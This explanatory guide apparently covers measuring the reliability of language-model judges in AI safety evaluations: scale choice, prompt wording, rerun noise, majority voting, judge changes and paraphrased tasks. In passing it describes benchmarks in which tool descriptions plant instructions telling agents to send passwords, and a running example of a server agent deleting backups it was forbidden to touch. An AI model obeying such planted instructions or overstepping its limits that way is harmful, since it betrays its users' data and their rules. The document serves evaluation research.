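When a model judge returns a score rather than a label, the range of the scale can affect how closely it agrees with human raters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items covered toxicity, moral choices, factual answers, summaries and other subjects. Agreement here is the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score.

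| Scale | All items | Toxicity items | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.567 |

The 0–5 scale was best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small and each subject had only 25 items. On one benchmark of open-ended questions, 0–10 was best. The human raters also agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale than on the others, which may explain part of its weaker results. Averaging six models makes the result look better, since individual models scored between 0.60 and 0.82 on the 0–5 scale.

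For a safety evaluator, the differences between subjects matter more than which scale did best. On every scale, agreement was poor for summaries and fairly good for toxicity. Li and colleagues also found that a model's own scores did not always convert directly from one scale to another. Evaluators should therefore recheck the cut-off against human labels after any change of scale, because halving it when moving from a ten-point to a five-point scale may not keep the old error rates.

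### How much the wording of a judge's instructions matters

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each prompt to score six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. It rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another, while GPT-4.1's rate ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Half the prompts asked the judge to assess each claim separately, and half gave it an expert persona, but these choices mattered less than surface wording. Among prompts that matched on both features, DeepSeek V3's rate still varied by up to 20 percentage points.

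Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six-model average moved. The shared definition of harm was specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which is hard to apply to a song lyric or a paraphrased chapter. The prompt's wording may have affected the verdicts here because the rubric was unclear, and a clearer rule on copyright might help more than a better-phrased prompt.

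Zhang had no human labels to check which prompt gave the right verdicts, and nobody confirmed that the 12 prompts meant the same thing. The experiment also did not measure how often the judge changed its verdict when an identical prompt was repeated.

Weng and colleagues addressed the last two problems. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original, and the researchers counted a rewrite as equivalent only if all three agreed. They then subtracted the flips that occurred when they reran the original policy. The remainder was smaller than Zhang's figures might suggest, though not negligible.

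| Judge | Flips on reruns | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were noise, but without the rerun figures it would have looked about as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash. The most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front, which added 9.1% to DeepSeek-V3.2's flips. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, flipped no more often on rewrites than on reruns. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on clear cases with equivalent rewrites, but that share includes flips that were noise.

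These results don't transfer from one rubric to another, so evaluators have to test the rubric they are using. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from being the judge least affected by equivalent rewrites to being the most affected of the four smaller judges.

Ratings may be more sensitive to wording than labels are. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges ordinary evaluation tasks, with two wordings per item and a repeat of each wording. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, they agreed with themselves 18 points less often across wordings than across repeats. The gap was only 3 to 6 points on three tasks with two possible answers. People have not checked the pairs of wordings in this benchmark either, but they should. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version after finding, among other faults, that one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers,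 which made judges that answered both prompts correctly look inconsistent.

Repeating each verdict doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored ten questions 20 times with each of two prompts, and the majority verdict on several questions depended on the prompt.

### A procedure for testing the wording

1. Write the main version of the instructions and fix it before the judge scores any test traces.
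2. Write three or more alternatives. Vary the sentence structure, the choice of synonyms, and the order of the rules and exceptions, but keep the labels and output format the same.
3. Have three people who did not write the alternatives compare each one with the main version. The checklist that Weng and colleagues used covers the force of each rule, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the threshold of risk. Rewrite any version on which the three don't all agree.
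4. Run every version on the test traces and the calibration traces, and run the main version twice.
5. Report the main version's unsafe rate, the range across versions, and the number of traces that flip in each direction.

Fixing the main version in advance, like fixing a cut-off, stops developers from picking whichever gives the most favourable result. With Zhang's 12 prompts, a developer who chose afterwards could have lowered DeepSeek V3's reported harmful rate by almost two thirds without changing the model.

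In the running example, the results might look like this.

| Version | Flagged | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 60 (6.0%) | – | – | – |
| Main, run again | 60 (6.0%) | 6 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Sentences restructured | 59 (5.9%) | 9 | 8 | 1.7% |
| Exceptions moved to the front | 43 (4.3%) | 21 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Synonyms | 77 (7.7%) | 7 | 24 | 3.1% |

The report would give an unsafe rate of 6.0%, with a range of 4.3% to 7.7% across four equivalent wordings. Restructuring the sentences made little more difference than a rerun. The other two versions shifted the rate in opposite directions, and McNemar's test gives p-values of about 0.001 and 0.003, so neither shift is likely to be due to chance.

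This range depends on how many versions the evaluator wrote, and writing more can only widen it, so it is not a confidence interval. It also describes raw rates. The judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% were measured on the main version, and using them to correct the other rates would give −0.9% and 3.6%. The calibration runs in step 4 give error rates for each version and show whether the synonyms helped the judge catch more violations or only raised more false alarms. If another version proves more accurate, the evaluator can use it in the next evaluation.

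When a report compares two models, it should give the difference between them under every version of the prompt. Zhang found that the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed depending on the prompt in 84% of resampled datasets, while DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe.

Reading the flipped traces may reveal a cause that the totals don't show. If most of the 21 traces that became "safe" involve an agent with partial permission, the exceptions need clearer wording, and the raters may have been unsure about those traces too.

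### Why a high correlation can hide a shift

Correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores. Reports sometimes use it to support a judge prompt, by comparing the prompt's scores with those from another version.

Suppose a judge scores the 1,000 traces from 1 to 10, and the evaluator flags every trace that scores 7 or more. With the first version of the prompt, 60 traces score 7 or more and another 45 score exactly 6. The second version raises every score by one point. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the evaluator now flags 105 traces, and the unsafe rate rises from 6% to 10.5%.

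Rankings of models can also stay the same while the harmful rates change. Across Zhang's 12 prompts, the average rank correlation was 0.89. The two prompts that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest and highest harmful rates ranked all six models in the same order. Yet between those two prompts, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate rose from 13.3% to 37.5%, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 3.9% to 17.5%. Either prompt could be used to compare which model is safer, but Kimi K2.5 would meet a 10% limit with the first prompt and exceed it with the second.

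The same happens with real scores. On shortened PERSUADE essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated at 0.90 with the expected scores but were off by an average of 1.3 points on a six-point scale. Weng and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 between original and rewritten policies, yet 2.9% to 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail. If all the switches went in the same direction, the unsafe rate would shift by up to 7.4 percentage points, more than the entire 6% unsafe rate in the running example.

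## Repeating the verdict and changing the judge

A judge's verdicts can change even when the trace and prompt stay the same. In the wording test, running the main prompt a second time changed 12 of the 1,000 verdicts. Rerunning the judge measures this variation, not how the agent's behaviour varies with a new seed.

### Why an identical request can return a different verdict

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one. The temperature setting controls how the software picks. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random using the model's probabilities. At a lower temperature *T*, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which increases the chance of picking the most likely tokens.

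Suppose the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "unsafe" rises to 69%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so every repeated verdict is "unsafe", which hides how close the case is.

A seed fixes the random draws, so the same probabilities lead to the same choices. At a temperature of 0 there are no random draws. Neither setting fixes the probabilities, which can differ slightly between identical requests because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. On most machines, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The resulting difference can change which of two almost tied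 tokens is chosen. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one different word near the start can lead to a different verdict.

Two other causes lie outside the evaluator's settings file. First, if the evaluation software sends no temperature, the provider's default applies. Second, a provider can update a model, or the system that runs it, without changing the model's name. Evaluators can't prevent this with a request setting, but they can by running an open-weight model on their own machines, although rounding can still vary there.

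### A missing setting in a safety test

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the first of these problems in aisev, the open-source safety-testing code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on single items near the pass mark reached about 50%, as high as if the pass-or-fail verdicts were random.

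Tamba then tried to remove the variation, using 690 calls to models from two providers. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the number of changed verdicts but did not eliminate them. Even under forced greedy decoding, which allows only the most likely token at each step, the verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting.

These items were near the boundary between pass and fail, where changes are most likely, so the results show that the usual fix is incomplete but not how many verdicts would change in an ordinary test. Anyone with the code or the judge logs can check whether the temperature was set, and a report that leaves it out may come from an evaluator who never set one.

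### High and low repeatability

Other researchers have found judges to be much steadier. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran 12 models with three prompts each on 534 items, most of them about harmful or otherwise unwanted output. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers from 0 to 10, with three seeds.

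Two other studies found less stability. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models decide three times whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times each.

| Study | Material | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamba | Borderline pass-or-fail items | 1, by default | Up to about 50% disagreement on an item |
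| Tamba | 7 borderline items | Greedy decoding | 1 or 2 items changed |
| Biskupski and Kleber | 534 items with two possible labels | 0 | At least 95.54% agreement over five runs |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 15 exam answers | 0 | Alpha of 0.998 (Claude 4.6 Opus), 0.945 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.877 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Summaries, consistent or not | Random sampling on | Alpha of 0.33 (Llama 3.1), 0.63 (a DeepSeek-R1 model) and 0.79 (Qwen3) |
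| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 29 pairs of answers of similar quality | 1 | 86% of verdicts matched the judge's own majority |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | The same pairs | 0 | 95% matched |

The choice of items explains much of the conflict. In the running example, suppose all 12 changes came from 24 traces on which the judge is evenly split, and the other 976 verdicts never change. Two runs of the same judge then agree on 98.8% of all traces but on only 50% of the borderline ones. The questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* divide in a similar way. On 14 of them, an average of 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15.

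Some items can be unstable even when the overall figures are high. If Biskupski and Kleber's percentage is an average over pairs of runs, their least stable judge changed its verdict at least once on roughly 40 to 60 of the 534 items. They had also kept only the 12 of 37 models that did best in earlier rounds, and they used single exchanges in English. Long agent traces could be harder to judge consistently.

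Studies also count disagreement in different ways. If a judge flags a trace 30% of the time, then 30% of its verdicts go against the majority, the chance that two runs differ is 42%, and the chance of at least one change in 20 runs is over 99%. A flip rate reported without a definition and a number of runs could mean any of these.

On a graded scale, alpha compares the variation in a judge's repeated scores for the same answer with the spread of scores across all the answers. The exam answers ranged from very poor to very good, so small changes in score barely lowered alpha. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.39 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. But in the main grading, the model gave 8 of the 15 answers between 4.5 and 5.5 points. With a pass mark of 5, a change of half a point or a point could reverse several results while alpha stayed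 high.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows the same thing with temperature. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Yet the rank correlation between the average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The order was easy to preserve because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging five scores removed much of the noise.

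Repeatability also varies between models. With the same prompt and temperature, Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly repeatable on the exam answers and GPT-5.4 Pro was not. Model size doesn't reliably predict repeatability, since Biskupski and Kleber found that some smaller models were steadier than GPT-4o. Evaluators therefore have to measure the repeatability of the model they use as the judge.

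This noise may matter little for the overall unsafe rate. With 24 evenly split traces, the total would typically vary by two or three flags between runs, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The corrected rate's interval, 0 to 5.5%, is far wider. Rerun noise matters more when one trace can decide the result, when a task counts as unsafe after a single flag, or when two models are only a few flags apart.

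### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

Evaluators often deal with unstable verdicts by collecting several and taking the majority. If five verdicts on a trace are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right when at least three are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If each verdict has only a 30% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 16%.

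| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether that verdict is right or wrong. Suppose the judge, without the system message, flags the server agent's violation only 10% of the time. A majority vote of five would catch it only about 1% of the time, and the near-unanimous "safe" verdicts would look like strong evidence that the agent had behaved safely. Adding more votes doesn't help with the 24 evenly split traces.

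A judge that is right 70% of the time on average could be right every time on 70% of the traces and wrong every time on the rest. Five votes would then be no better than one. Real judges fall somewhere between this extreme and making independent errors on each vote. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures this with a correlation, ρ, that is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the votes on an item are right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

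Their formula lets the chance of a correct verdict vary from item to item, following a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the accuracy of one vote and *s* = 1/ρ − 1. With *p* at 70% and ρ at 0.7, a majority of five is right about 71% of the time, compared with 84% if the votes were independent. On the tricky pairs, the formula's predictions typically missed the observed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence missed by 7.8. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

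Haldar and Hockenmaier found similar gains. On the summaries, taking the majority verdict from three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek-R1 model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. They also concluded that turning off random sampling harms accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drop was 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single runs.

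*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that it takes 11 votes, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes. On the less stable questions, even 50 votes were not enough. Matching the majority only reproduces the judge's own preference, which may be wrong, so collecting this many votes does not ensure accuracy.

Voting also changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the calibration traces need the same majority rule as the main test.

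### Rerun noise and the identity of the judge

Running one judge repeatedly doesn't show whether another judge would reach the same verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each model's single verdicts matched its own majority verdict 86% of the time at a temperature of 1. The two models' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). Taking majorities removed most of the random variation, so much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the models.

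The ten-point gap is uncertain, because with 29 questions the 95% interval for the 76% runs from about 58% to 88%. The two percentages also measure different things, since one compares single verdicts with a majority and the other compares two majorities. Because the order of the answers changed at random between runs, some of the "within-judge" variation is position bias, which would not affect a judge that labels one trace at a time. If the order also varied in the runs at a temperature of 0, position bias could explain part of the variation that the paper attributes to batching and rounding.

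Adding judges from other model families still leaves overlapping errors. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. The judges shared a prompt, so any fault in it would affect them all.

The Thai exam shows how a panel can agree on one reading of an unclear rule. In three of the 15 answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not specify how many points to deduct for that. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then collected grades from 26 models. Of these, 22 averaged 5 or more on the three answers, and none consistently graded as low as the strict examiner.

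Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three main model judges and 0.36 for the examiners. This doesn't show that the models were better graders, because nearly all of the difference comes from a question that the rules left open. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. A safety rubric that does not mention failed attempts could produce the same pattern, with model judges agreeing about the server agent while human experts disagree with one another. Two human raters might reveal the omission in the rubric, but a larger panel of models would not.

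Having a judge review its own verdict does not provide an independent check either. When Biskupski and Kleber tested this with six models, nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate. Debate between two judges had larger effects in Yang and colleagues' tests, raising one pair's final accuracy by 32 percentage points over its first round. However, their software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer and did not record how often this happened, so they do not attribute the improvement to the debate itself.

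### When the judge's version changes

Evaluators sometimes replace a judge because the provider withdraws it or because a newer model seems better. Yang and colleagues compared successive models in two series, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four MiniMax releases, on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a gain in accuracy that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next largest. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before.

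The releases are still not interchangeable, because judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose a new version of the running example's judge gives these results on the calibration set.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe traces flagged | 40 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Safe traces passed | 190 of 200 | 184 of 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Expected flagged rate if 1.3% of traces are unsafe | 6.0% | 9.1% |

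Accuracy hardly changes, but the flagged rate rises by half even though the agent is the same. Choosing a judge from the same model family gives little reassurance. Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the largest biases among their 21 judges. A good ranking on a different benchmark gives little reassurance either, since Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on one of their benchmarks and twentieth on another.

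A new version of the judge therefore needs its own run on the labelled traces. If the old judge is still available, it should also score the new test traces, so that readers can tell a change in the agent from a change in the judge.

A judge model can be updated without notice, so one precaution is to keep a fixed set of perhaps 100 traces and have the judge score them at the start and end of each evaluation. Borderline verdicts will change anyway, so they are weak evidence of an update. But if verdicts change on several traces that had received the same verdict in every earlier run, something in the judge or its software has probably changed.

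### A procedure for reruns and second judges

1. **Rerun a random sample.** Draw traces at random from the test and have the judge score each one five times with the settings used in the main evaluation. This estimates how often an ordinary verdict is unstable.
2. **Rerun a borderline sample.** Include traces with scores near the cut-off, traces on which the raters disagreed, and traces that changed in earlier tests. Count only the new verdicts, because a trace picked for having changed once would otherwise inflate the flip rate.
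3. **Report the two samples separately.** Their average depends on how many borderline traces the evaluator happened to add.
4. **Score a subset with a judge from another family.** Give it the same rubric and the same text. Include traces that the main judge flagged and a random selection of those it passed.
5. **Send disputed serious cases to people.** A case is disputed if the main judge's verdicts vary or the second judge disagrees.
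6. **Repeat the validation when the judge changes.** A new version, provider, prompt or voting rule needs new error rates.

Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, argue for a rule like the fifth step, in which low agreement between evaluators triggers human review of critical verdicts. Their examples are sorting hospital patients after surgery and scheduling access to nuclear sites, where some errors are much worse than others. Someone testing agents could likewise review a disputed verdict about deleted backups before one about a broken formatting rule. The criteria for "serious" should be written down before the judge scores anything.

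This rule cannot catch a mistake that every judge makes every time, so people still need to read a random sample of the traces on which all the verdicts agree.

For the running example, the results might look like this.

| Check | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, five verdicts each | 200 | 5 changed at least once (2.5%; 95% interval 1.1% to 5.7%) |
| Borderline sample, five verdicts each | 40 | 22 changed at least once (55%) |
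| Second judge, on flagged traces | 60 | Passed 21 |
| Second judge, on a random sample of passed traces | 200 | Flagged 6 |

The last two rows contain 27 disputes, few enough for people to read them all. The 6 new flags deserve particular attention because they come from a sample of only 200 of the 940 passed traces. If people confirm 2 of them as unsafe, the main judge may have missed about 9 unsafe traces among the 940.

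Human labels can replace the judge's verdicts on disputed traces, but correcting the unsafe rate would then require referring calibration traces by the same rule to reviewers who have not seen the reference labels. It is simpler to leave the judge's unsafe rate at 6% and report the reviewers' findings beside it.

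## Repeating the test with new seeds and reworded tasks

The evaluator has to run the server agent again to learn how often it would target the backups, because rerunning the judge only rescores the same trace. The agent might target them on every attempt or on one attempt in fifty. The evaluator can rerun the agent in three ways.

| Repeat | Change to the server test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
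| New seed | None; the agent starts again with the same instructions on a restored server | Does the agent do the same thing again? |
| Paraphrase | "Free some disk space" becomes "The disk is nearly full, please clear some room" | Does its conduct depend on the wording? |
| New task | The agent has to move a database, and the rule protects customer records | Does it break rules in other jobs? |

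A run with a new seed is a fair repeat only if the agent starts from the same conditions. If the first run deleted the old log files, an agent starting on the same server would find less to delete and have more reason to touch the backups. Some providers don't accept a seed, but a fresh run without one serves the same purpose.

Editing a few words can create a new task if the edit changes what the agent may do. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes such edits deliberately, varying the agent's authorisation and the consequences of its action while keeping each task's topic and tools the same. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a test of shopping agents, separates these edits from those that leave the task unchanged. It has 24 paraphrases of the user's instruction and eight edits to irrelevant details such as clause order, plus a separate set of five permission levels, from buying only when certain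 to "just buy the best match". An agent may be right to buy more often at the fifth level, but not because the clause order changed.

### Small models' refusals over 20 runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance.

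Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 responses that have the most common label. A request with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliant ones scores 0.70. The index is 1 when all the labels match.

| Model | Average index | Label changed in 20 runs | Changed over 5 seeds, temperature 0 | Changed over 5 seeds, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
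| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The percentages in the third column (18% to 28%) count any change among three labels. With two labels, the average falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe, or to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Much of the instability also comes from copyright requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests had an index below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Zhang's judge was also most sensitive to the wording of its prompt on copyright, so an unclear rubric may explain part of the result.

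Some of the label changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response all five times to 154 of the requests. The judge, running at its default temperature of 1, still gave mixed labels to 9 of those 154, so it caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The number could be much higher, because this check covers only identical responses. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of them. For Llama 3.1, though, it gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 sets of identical responses.

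Larsen also recalculated the results using only responses on which Claude 3.5 Haiku and a second judge agreed. The share of requests that changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that the filter can also remove real changes in the model's behaviour, so the difference is not an estimate of judge noise.

All four models are small, the requests involve no tools or jailbreaks, and no humans checked the labels. The study gives good reason to run a safety test more than once, but it is weak evidence of how often a frontier model or an agent would change its behaviour.

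### Stronger models and agents

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, ran coding agents on 212 tasks with built-in hazards, such as a tool whose description contains an instruction to send it passwords. Each agent attempted each task four times, in a fresh environment. Programs checked for harm, for example by looking for a planted password in the receiving service's records, so the results had no noise from a judge. An agent may avoid harm simply because it can't do the task, so a task counted only if the agent completed a harmless version of it in all four attempts.

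The table covers three of the 11 models. Each pairing joins a task with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools.

| Model | Pairings | Harm in no runs | Harm in 1 to 3 runs | Harm in all 4 runs | Average rate of harm | Harm in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,010 | 75% | 16% | 9% | 16.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 769 | 75% | 12% | 13% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 824 | 40% | 16% | 44% | 52.0% | 59.6% |

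Stronger models are therefore inconsistent too, but most of their failures are on tasks that they fail repeatedly. If each run of Opus 4.8 had an independent 19.1% chance of causing harm, 57% of the pairings would have had at least one harmful run in four, but only 25.4% did. The average rate varied little across the four rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points, but an average can be stable even when many tasks have mixed outcomes.

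*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 agent safety cases three times. The overall rate of successful attacks was fairly stable, but the number of successful attacks changed between runs in 14 of the 30 risk categories. Each category had only two cases on average, so a single run is a poor guide to where an agent is weak.

Tests of ability give mixed evidence on how much results vary between repeated runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks with five seeds each. On 48 of them, it fully succeeded with either all five seeds or none. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found substantial variation between repeats, even at temperature 0. Neither measured safety, so an evaluator can't use them to decide how many runs a safety test needs.

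### The same request in different words

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese version, a mix of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same texts at temperature 0.

| Model | Unsafe on the original | Unsafe on the worst single form | Unsafe on at least one form |
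|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Rewording did not make the models less safe on average. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and only one of those was an increase in unsafe responses. But different requests failed in different forms, so 5% to 13% of all requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other.

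The last column could be higher simply because more attempts give more chances of failure. To check, the researchers ran the original wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording, none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, so chance does not explain the extra failures for these two models.

Larsen's models changed labels on 5% to 12% of requests at the same temperature, but differences between the studies could help reconcile this with the paraphrase study's result. The judge in the paraphrase study ran at temperature 0 and gave a yes-or-no verdict on harm, and the study had no copyright category, where Larsen found the most instability.

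Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a larger flip rate in *OpenSafeIntent*, where they gave 20 models five wordings of each of 115 requests that could serve good or bad purposes. On average, 53% of the sets of five had only safe answers, 21% had only unsafe ones and 25% had both. They report no repeated runs with the same wording, and they left hosted models at their default temperatures. The 25% therefore combines the effects of wording, chance and the judge.

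Neither study tested agents. For an agent, a paraphrase could also change which files it opens first, and everything that follows.

### Checking that a paraphrase is still the same task

A paraphrase should leave the harm, the difficulty and the agent's permission unchanged. These edits to the server test would each fail.

| Edit | What it changes |
|---|---|
| "Do not touch the backup folder" becomes "try to avoid the backup folder" | Permission: a ban is now a preference |
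| "Free some space" becomes "free 50 GB", when the old logs hold only 20 GB | Difficulty: the agent can't finish by deleting logs |
| A new sentence mentions a second copy of the backups | Harm: deleting them would now do less damage |

Independent reviewers should compare each paraphrase with the original before anyone runs the test, as with reworded judge instructions. They should check whether the two versions match in the requested conduct, the permission, the likely harm and the information supplied. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, says the answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method should also stay fixed.

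It is hard to judge by reading whether a reworded task is more difficult, so the evaluator should test it. Following the harmless versions of tasks in *V³AST-Bench*, the evaluator can remove the hazard, for example by taking the backups off the server, and run the agent on each wording. If the agent finishes the job 95% of the time with the original and 70% with the paraphrase, the paraphrase is harder. A lower unsafe rate on that wording might then only mean that the agent gave up before it reached the backups.

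In the study of 370 requests, the judge found that the harmful intent survived in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. Some of the apparent safety on indirect questions therefore came from milder requests. Excluding the versions that had lost the harmful intent barely changed the main result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of at least one unsafe answer fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the same model judged both intent and safety, so human reviewers would have made this check more convincing.

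### How much each kind of repeat helps

The design has four levels. Each task has several paraphrases, the agent runs each paraphrase with several seeds, and the judge scores each trace one or more times. For *I* tasks, *P* paraphrases per task, *S* seeds per paraphrase and *R* judge runs per trace, the variance of the average unsafe rate is:

task variance/*I* + paraphrase variance/(*IP*) + seed variance/(*IPS*) + judge variance/(*IPSR*)

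The standard error is the square root of this sum. A pilot study can supply the four variances. For yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator finds the share of verdict pairs that differ and halves it to get the combined variance of everything that changed between the two verdicts. Suppose a pilot with an unsafe rate of 10% gives these results.

| Pair of verdicts | Share that differ | Half | New source of variance |
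|---|---|---|---|
| Same trace, judged twice | 2% | 0.01 | Judge: 0.01 |
| Same wording, two seeds | 8% | 0.04 | Seed: 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Same task, two paraphrases | 10% | 0.05 | Paraphrase: 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 |
| Two different tasks | 18% | 0.09 | Task: 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 |

An evaluator who runs everything once can't separate these sources. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by language models and uses three runs for that reason.

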